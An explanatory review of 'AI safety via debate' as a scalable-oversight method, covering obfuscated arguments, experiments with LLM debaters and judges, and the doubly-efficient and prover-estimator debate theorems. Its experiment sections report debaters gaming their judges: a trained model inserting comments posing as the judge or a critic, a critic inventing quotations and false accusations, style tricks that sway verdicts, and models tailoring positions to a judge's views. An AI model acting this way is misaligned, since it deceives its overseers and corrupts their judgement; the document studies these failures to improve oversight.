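Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that if a debater can also find a convincing but false reply to honest arguments, every statement can be defeated. The players then have nothing to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski's rule could even discourage honest objections. A debater gains 1 point for a true objection but then loses 2 if the opponent defeats it with a lie, so objecting is worthwhile on average only if the chance of that is below 50%.

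Demski conceded that his scoring rule had few advantages under these conditions. He thought it safest to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, true or false. The hope would then be that honest replies are easier to find than dishonest ones, at least during training.

An honest debater can lose to a false argument even when a decisive rebuttal exists. Suppose the dishonest debater falsely claims that a certain interval contains no factor of a number. Any factor in the interval refutes the claim, and the judge can check it with a single division, but the honest debater still loses if it cannot find one. In a comment on Demski's post, Barnes put the limit for debaters with bounded computation at roughly NP because of obfuscated arguments.

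Demski also gave an arithmetic example of a dishonest debater who never has to reach the mistake. One player correctly breaks down 2 + 2 = 4 into simpler sums. The other claims that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2, which is one less, must be 5. That player can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by appealing to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. When challenged to find an error in the first player's argument, the second replies that there must be one somewhere.

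Shah preferred rules that make each side contest a specific claim in the other's argument. If a debate might still follow only the dishonest player's argument, the judge could have both arguments explored in parallel, with twice the work. Exploring both would settle the dispute about 2 + 2, since anyone can see that 2 + 3 is not 6 and the correct argument soon ends, but it would not help a debater who had to choose among a million intervals.

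By the end of the exchange, Demski's case depended on how easily debaters find true and false replies during training, which he thought would be hard to establish with confidence. He wrote that spelling out the argument had somewhat reduced his belief in debate.

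## What experiments show about arguing the true side and the false side

Experiments can partly answer whether debaters find true replies more easily than false ones, but most approach the question indirectly, by measuring the judge's accuracy. In many of them, two copies of the same model debate, one defending a true answer and the other a false one, and the judge must choose between the answers. Accuracy is then the share of debates that the true side wins. If the true side wins more than half, accuracy alone does not show whether this is because its arguments are easier to find, because they sway the judge more, or because the judge could have guessed the answer without the debate.

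### Debaters arguing for and against their own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models argue better for positions they already hold. They put 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One question asked whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked each question five times and treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They discarded every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other on both sides of these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

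The study reports persuasiveness as Elo ratings, a points system borrowed from chess. A debater who leads by d points should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The effect could be as large as the difference between two models. In one format, o3 was about 100 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but the two were almost level when each argued for its own beliefs. Models also won more often as consultants when they believed what they were saying.

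Another result seems to contradict this. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds.

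The judge's own opinions may also explain why the side the debaters believe has an advantage. In debates where both sides spoke at once, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same position, compared with about 58% for a judge who tossed a coin. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, as language models may well do on whether to cheat in an exam, the believed side would usually win even with worse arguments. The experiment therefore shows that the believed side has an advantage, but not whether the advantage comes from the debater or the judge. It also doesn't directly test whether the true side has an advantage, because the questions have no agreed answers.

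The advantage matters most when both debaters share a false belief. Two copies of one model hold the same beliefs, so the copy that defends the truth would then be the one arguing against its belief. Suppose that the believed side wins 70% of debates and that the model's beliefs are right on 90% of questions. The true side wins

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

of all debates, which looks respectable, but it wins only 30% of those in which the shared belief is false. Making the copies swap sides would not help, since the disadvantage stays with the true answer.

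Letting debaters choose their own answers may not reveal what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its belief, the model often chose to defend the position the judge would prefer. Without that description, models rarely chose to argue against their beliefs.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The best results for debate come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, where people debated short stories, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. Accuracy after consultancy differed greatly depending on which side the consultant argued. Human consultants who defended the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since consultants defended each answer about equally often, judges must have been right roughly 88% of the time when the consultant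 defended the true answer.

GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern: judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the false answer and 74% when it argued for the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could often tell which side it was on. Debate between two copies of GPT-4 gave no measurable benefit over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. An experiment with poor liars can therefore make the truth look easier to defend than it would be against a skilled liar.

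Michael and colleagues also examined the debates between humans in which the judge reached the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either debater could reply. These categories overlap, but they distinguish failures to find arguments from failures of judging, which the accuracy figure does not. The researchers expect better debaters to miss less evidence, but note that dishonest debaters would improve too.

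In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about stories from the same collection. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The results below are for the most persuasive debaters.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
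| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI judge did no better than guessing without help, so prior knowledge of the stories cannot explain the 76%. The true side must have gained its advantage in the debate itself. By the Elo formula, two otherwise equal debaters produce an accuracy of α when defending the truth is worth

400 log₁₀(α/(1 − α))

points. That comes to about 200 points for an accuracy of 76% and about 350 for 88%.

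Khan and colleagues also measured this advantage in a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. A debater with a larger N searches more widely for arguments. The researchers rated each debater separately for defending true answers and for defending false ones. Debaters were more persuasive on the true side, and the difference was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

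This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the truth can be easier to argue, but the setting favoured the true side. The judge could trust the marked quotations, and a story usually contains more support for the right answer than for a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding evidence the judge lacks.

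The result is also an average over questions. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues had debaters swap answers and averaged the results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does the same for the same reason. This is a sensible way to compare debaters' skill, but it averages out the differences between answers that could bias verdicts. The truth could have an average advantage of 200 points even if the false side had the advantage on a minority of questions.

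Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in consultancy, where the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives a reason for caution, which is that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defended false answers, so the judge's acceptance rate was about 40 percentage points too high. Samuel Arnesen and others later trained a better calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate. According to the talk, debate was still the only method tested in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate judges.

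### Judges who can see the question and the proposed answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended these comparisons to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Because these comparisons measure average accuracy, they do not show whether the debaters failed to find good arguments or the judges failed to use them.

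In work summarised by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) also examined the gap in ability. They measured how often a weaker model successfully oversaw a stronger one in debate and in three other games, which involved hidden code backdoors, simulated war and the party game Mafia. At a given gap in Elo ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In every game, success became less likely as the stronger model pulled further ahead. These are also average success rates at different ability gaps, so they do not isolate the difficulty of arguing a particular side.

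The study by Elasky and colleagues comes closer to explaining when a critic helps. It used competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

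| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the models received a simpler prompt.

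In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic's input. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they present these two conditions as a hypothesis.

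In the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, and the judge rejected right answers about as often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt.

These results separate right answers from wrong ones, but they measure how well a judge uses a second opinion, which is a narrower question than whether an honest debater can beat a determined liar. The proposer argues for an answer it worked out itself, and the critic may agree. In the comments on *when does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that this was a way of structuring a grader and not a debate between adversaries, and the researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial.

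### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's prior beliefs can matter as much as the arguments. Carro and colleagues describe a study by Rahman and colleagues (2025) that tested whether debates about COVID-19 and climate change can correct those beliefs. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views, and some of the AI judges played characters with similar views. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, and the AI judges that played characters were more accurate than both the people and the other AI judges. The comparison does not establish which side had better arguments available.

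The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested this with statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate.

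The rise in people's accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but they began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be a return towards chance. People who heard a consultant ended about nine points lower than those who heard a debate. When the researchers combined people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

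AI judges with no assigned belief started with much higher accuracy, probably because their training data contained the facts. Debate had mixed effects on them.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
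| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if debate had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. By that standard, the study does not establish that debate harmed Claude Sonnet 4. The drop for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, is too large to attribute to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate, but they did not vary the gap directly.

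The averages hide changes in opposite directions. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief, its accuracy changed as follows.

| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Debate moved this judge further towards what it already believed, while consultancy moved it away. Other models differed: when assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so some of these changes may reflect how a model resolves that conflict. The debaters did not know the judge's belief, and judges with true and false beliefs saw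 the same debates, so the difference between their results measures a weakness of the judge.

In a further experiment, the AI judges discussed the debate among themselves. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models, judges in the minority instead gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, though the effect of mixing models was statistically clear only in the larger panels. Carro and colleagues say that the result for identical judges could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It might also mean that judges hold to a false assigned belief more stubbornly than to a true one.

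### Style and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether a debater can gain votes through style alone. In debates about four detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, added jargon or logical fallacies, or tried to fix the judge's attention on whatever came first.

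Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's support was about 17 points higher when it used the technique than when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point figure is half that difference. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

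The experiment applied each technique equally to the culprit's accuser and to the innocent suspect's accuser. This separates the judge's weakness from any advantage of arguing the truth. The main estimate pools the two cases, so it does not show whether the techniques help a liar more than an honest debater. Only one side used a technique in each rewritten debate. Two debaters trained against each other might both learn to use the techniques, and the effects might then partly cancel.

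The researchers also kept only the rewritten speeches that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side they argued for and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore overstate what such a style would do in a typical debate. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by rewarding whatever sways the judge.

Noticing the manipulation may have helped participants resist it. Those who correctly identified which side had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Only 30% identified it. The researchers asked participants about this after they had given their verdict, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

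People in this study were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference could come from speaking order or from the stories themselves, and four stories are too few to tell which. The true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, and the innocent suspect may have looked guiltier in the second pair.

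Carro and colleagues (2025) tested speaking order more carefully and found that the second speaker had an advantage. In their sequential format, the second debater sees the first debater's latest statement before replying and also has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, taking turns to speak first. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates and rarely more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The judge was an AI model, so human judges may respond differently.

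Showing the judge each debate in both orders removes the advantage of position only if both debaters write at the same time, as they did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In a sequential debate, the second debater responds to the first, so the researchers must run a new debate with the other side opening. These order effects come from the judge and the format, and they favour whichever side has the better place in the order, whether or not it is defending the truth.

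### What happens when debaters learn to win

Most of these experiments use models that have not been trained to debate. Training matters because it selects for whatever persuades one particular judge. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without an opponent began adding comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. They did not appear when the researchers trained a critic alongside the model.

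The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic helped more by preventing the later fall in accuracy.

In one test in this study, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers and then trained it to win. The model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a model with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. This supports the hope that honesty is the better strategy, at least on problems that the model can learn to solve.

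The critic learned to point out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal from the solver improved the weakened judge's verdicts but made no difference with the stronger judge. The solver also began to use capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

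In a separate experiment, researchers trained one critic to identify whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues think the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A better search for errors would not fix this, because a critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge.

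Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems, as Kenton and colleagues report. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic again learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy in both studies reflects the combined effect of better arguments and better manipulation, so on its own it cannot show how much each contributed.

### Giving one side more search than the other

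Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) came closest to testing what happens when one side searches harder for arguments than the other. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. They could then vary how hard each side searched by changing how many arguments it considered before choosing the best.

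Suppose that a debater draws n arguments at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and presents the one that the judge likes most. If the arguments are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the debater presents the argument ranked r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

A debater who draws one argument from a pool of 50 arguments presents the best one 2% of the time. With ten draws, the debater presents the best argument 18% of the time and one of the best five 65% of the time.

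The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual logic and formal mathematics. On the programming problems, without a critic, a proposer that searched harder won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Making the critic search harder as well, with ten draws instead of one, had no significant effect on accuracy.

This result leaves open whether unequal search does harm. The estimates became noisier as the critic searched harder, and Arcadia Alignment could not rule out small effects in either direction. The problems may also have been too easy for a better critic to matter. To save money, the researchers had the critic write without first reasoning in private. It often raised several mistaken objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critic. The researchers measured how often the chosen solution was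 correct, but did not report separately how extra search affected debates over right solutions and debates over wrong ones.

None of these studies measures how often the true side wins when one debater searches harder for arguments than the other by a known amount. A direct test could give one debater a single attempt at each argument and the other debater 16 attempts, then swap which one defends the truth. It would also need to report results for each question, to show where the false answer is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues came closest, because their tournament matched debaters of unequal strength and rated them separately on true and false answers, but each rating combines the model's general ability with how hard it searched. If defending the truth is worth 200 rating points, as their 76% accuracy implies, a debater defending the false answer would win half of the debates if it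 were 200 points stronger than its opponent. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, o3 led Gemini 2.0 Flash by about 200 points.

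## Protocols that no longer require the opponent to find the flaw

Neither debater can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so training a better critic does not help. Theorists have therefore changed the rules of debate. One protocol makes a debater write out its argument in enough detail that an opponent can find any flaw by checking every step. A later protocol lets the opponent win by saying how uncertain it is.

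### Completeness and soundness

Theorists assess a debate protocol by its completeness and soundness. A protocol is complete if an honest debater defending a true claim can win, and sound if an honest debater opposing a false claim can win, in both cases whatever the opponent does. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a judge who rejects every claim gives perfect soundness but no completeness. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to achieve both.

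*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) expresses its guarantees as two probabilities, c and s, with c above 1/2 and s below it. Alice defends the claim and Bob opposes it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If it is false, an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of persuading the judge to at most s, whatever Alice does. A modest gap between c and s is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

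The 2018 theorem gave similar guarantees but allowed the honest debater unlimited computation. The 2024 definition limits the honest debater's computation and leaves the dishonest debater's unlimited.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently. Suppose a computation of T steps would settle the question, and some of the steps are human judgements, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. The debate uses the same cross-examination as the February 2026 result on how little a judge must read. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For steps that are human judgements, Alice predicts what a person would say, so the judge asks a person at most one question.

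The 2024 theorem also shows that an honest debater on either side needs only on the order of T log T steps, not much more than it takes to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. Bob can redo each step and compare it with Alice's, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from unlimited computing power. For problems of this kind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

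The protocol saves human effort because the judge needs to ask for only one human judgement, even if the computation includes 10,000. The same method works when the hard part is finding a solution. Alice first presents a solution, then writes out the steps that check it.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice give a probability at each step. In an example from the 2024 paper, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves one study out and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

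Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long computation. The protocol therefore requires that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most e, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Ke, for some fixed number K. Averaging a population's answers meets this condition, but checking whether an odd number of people answered "yes" does not. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of recording each answer wrongly, the expected error in the average is at most 0.1 percentage points, while the odd-or-even answer is wrong 43% of the time.

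The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. A less cautious design could use fewer, but ordinary sampling at that precision still takes hundreds of thousands.

The main drawback is the amount of work debaters must do, because T counts steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if a model has learned a shortcut from its training data, the checkable version of its reasoning could be as long as the whole dataset. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by accepting only arguments that debaters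 can write out and check in full.

### Stating doubts instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate returns to arguments that branch, so that the debaters explore only a small part of the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed it in June 2025 and corrected the paper in July 2026. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. Alice receives a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
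2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, and can say how the subclaims depend on one another.
4. An agreed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
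5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the verdict.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. Alice chooses which subclaim to contest, so she has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. In earlier protocols Bob made that choice, so he had to find Alice's mistake.

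Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would contest one at random and lose 99 times out of 100. Under the new rules, he says that the original claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true.

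Alice must now pick a subclaim and say whether the 99% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low and a person then judges the subclaim, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero. If she hides the flaw again by splitting that subclaim into another 100, Bob gives each new subclaim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and her usual gain shrinks to 0.0001. The dispute about the factors of a large number has this form, with many intervals that might contain a factor.

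Bob has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he gave each of the 100 subclaims an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 37%, which contradicts his statement that the claim is certainly false. Alice could predict the contradiction and collect the reward for it.

### Why the stakes rise

An honest Alice must also be able to beat a Bob who lies about his probabilities, which he can do by spreading a large error thinly over many subclaims. The protocol limits this tactic through the argument's stability, which the theorem measures by a number ρ. If Bob's overall probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability these estimates imply for the claim is within ρε of the truth.

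For example, suppose a claim is true, ρ is 2, and Alice splits the claim once before a person judges. The stakes are 1/4 for the opening reward, 1/2 for the comparison in step 4 and 1 for the human verdict. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of 20%, which is 80 points too low. He must then either contradict himself by telling the truth about the subclaims, or stay consistent and be at least 40 points off on at least one subclaim, which Alice will pick.

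| Bob's strategy | Opening reward | Comparison | Human verdict | Alice's total | Total with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Lies about the claim only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Lies consistently | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

Bob wants Alice's total to be low. With equal stakes he would do best by lying consistently, because his error shrinks from 80 points to 40 over the rounds, so he loses less at the end than he gained at the start. Raising the stakes by a factor of ρ in each round cancels this advantage, and he then does best by being honest.

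### The theorem

The theorem concerns questions x of n bits, drawn from some distribution. L(x) is the correct answer, A(x) is Alice's answer, and V is her total payoff.

For completeness, suppose that an honest Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims in her argument and that the argument has stability ρ. She can then secure an expected payoff of

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. If each of these conditions fails on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a share 1 − 2γ.

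For soundness, take any strategy for Alice. Some Bob holds her average payoff over the questions to

E[V] < Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin as small as one likes. This Bob is a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

in which each elementary operation may consult Alice's strategy. The soundness result does not require her argument to be stable, or her subclaims to be ones that anybody can answer.

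With ρ = 2 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most 0.05 + η. With a margin of η = 0.005, honesty earns more, and training can in principle detect the difference. In an ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per round, a Bob who contested subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 debates, so a signal of one part in 16 is a large improvement.

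However, the estimator in the proof is enormous. With those numbers, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ times n, before the constant factor omitted by the O notation. With 100 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁹⁰. This Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers, which makes the formula exponential in q, so q must stay fixed as questions get longer. Simple cases don't need such a large Bob. If one subclaim among 100 is false, his whole strategy can be stated in one sentence. But the theorem does not show that a Bob of practical size can handle every argument a real prover might construct.

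### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

Each subclaim is either true or false, so Bob's 99% is never exactly right. Soundness requires only that Alice cannot tell, on average over the questions, whether a set of answers is correct or was drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such probabilities indistinguishable from the truth.

Suppose half the subclaims are about large numbers and half are about small ones, and 3% of the first group and 1% of the second are false. If Bob gives every subclaim a 2% chance of being false, he is right on average, but Alice can beat him by picking a subclaim about large numbers and saying that 2% is too low. She gains one percentage point on average. Bob can prevent this by giving 3% for subclaims about large numbers and 1% for those about small numbers. If Alice knows no other way to sort the subclaims,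 she then can't gain anything.

The proof constructs Bob by repeating this kind of correction. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them to defeat it. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits the number of adjustments he needs, however hard the subclaims are to answer. Bob can reproduce every test because he can consult Alice.

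Nobody could carry out the construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce one.

Bob's errors average to approximately zero, both over all the questions and over every group of subclaims that Alice can pick out. The judges in the earlier examples of biased verdicts did not meet this standard. Bob can still be badly wrong about a single subclaim, as he is about the false one among the 100.

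### Honest arguments that the estimator can defeat

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, and so is the claim. A dishonest Bob can say what the honest Bob said before, that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being the false one. His estimates are consistent, and he is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim. Alice can gain 0.01 by saying that his 99% probability that a subclaim is true is too low.

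Here ρ is 100, because errors of one point in the subclaims completely overturn the conclusion. With one round of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice only 1/10,000. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it makes long all-or-nothing arguments almost useless even to an honest debater. Many mathematical proofs are arguments of this kind, because they fail if any step fails.

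Beth Barnes, commenting on the post that introduced the protocol, admired the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. She had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She hoped for rules that would also accept a long and delicate argument if the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained the flaw, if there was one. Geoffrey Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

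An argument is less fragile when several independent lines of evidence support it. In code review, Alice might offer many tests of a program, so that Bob can doubt any one of them and still believe that the program works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a majority vote over enough independent evidence can make an argument stable. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If several pieces of evidence share an error, the vote can give the wrong answer, so the failed assumption threatens soundness too.

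### The first definition of stability

The 2025 definition of stability assumed Bob could do more than he can. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrated the definition with an example in which Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and should then give the main claim, say, 95%. Errors would then shrink from the subclaims to the main claim.

Errors shrink if Bob's doubts about the subclaims are independent. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are, and all three are true. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is only 2.8%. But he can instead give a 15% chance that exactly two are false, with the three possible pairs equally likely, and an 85% chance that none are. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the claim now has a 15% chance, so his error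 on the claim is half again as large as his error on each subclaim.

The original definition did not cover this case because it limited the error in Bob's probability for each subclaim given any possible answers to the earlier ones. In the example, Bob makes a large error by saying that the second subclaim has a 50% chance of being false if the first is false. But Alice can exploit this error only when a draw from his probabilities makes the first subclaim false, which happens one time in ten.

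The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and accounts for correlated doubts. With this definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever some set of wrong answers could reverse an argument's conclusion. The original theorem assumed a factor of 1/2 and guaranteed an honest prover a payoff of about 1/n. The corrected payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), which falls with every extra round unless ρ is 1. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, it is about one in four million.

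### What the estimator must know about the prover

The soundness guarantee applies to a Bob fitted to one particular Alice. If Alice changes her strategy, the same Bob may start to lose. This is a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns against a Bob who has adapted to her.

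*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers this much weaker, and harder to train for, than a guarantee that one honest strategy works against every opponent. It also notes that the soundness result covers only the average over questions. An Alice who is honest on nearly all questions but dishonest on a few important ones would lose little on average.

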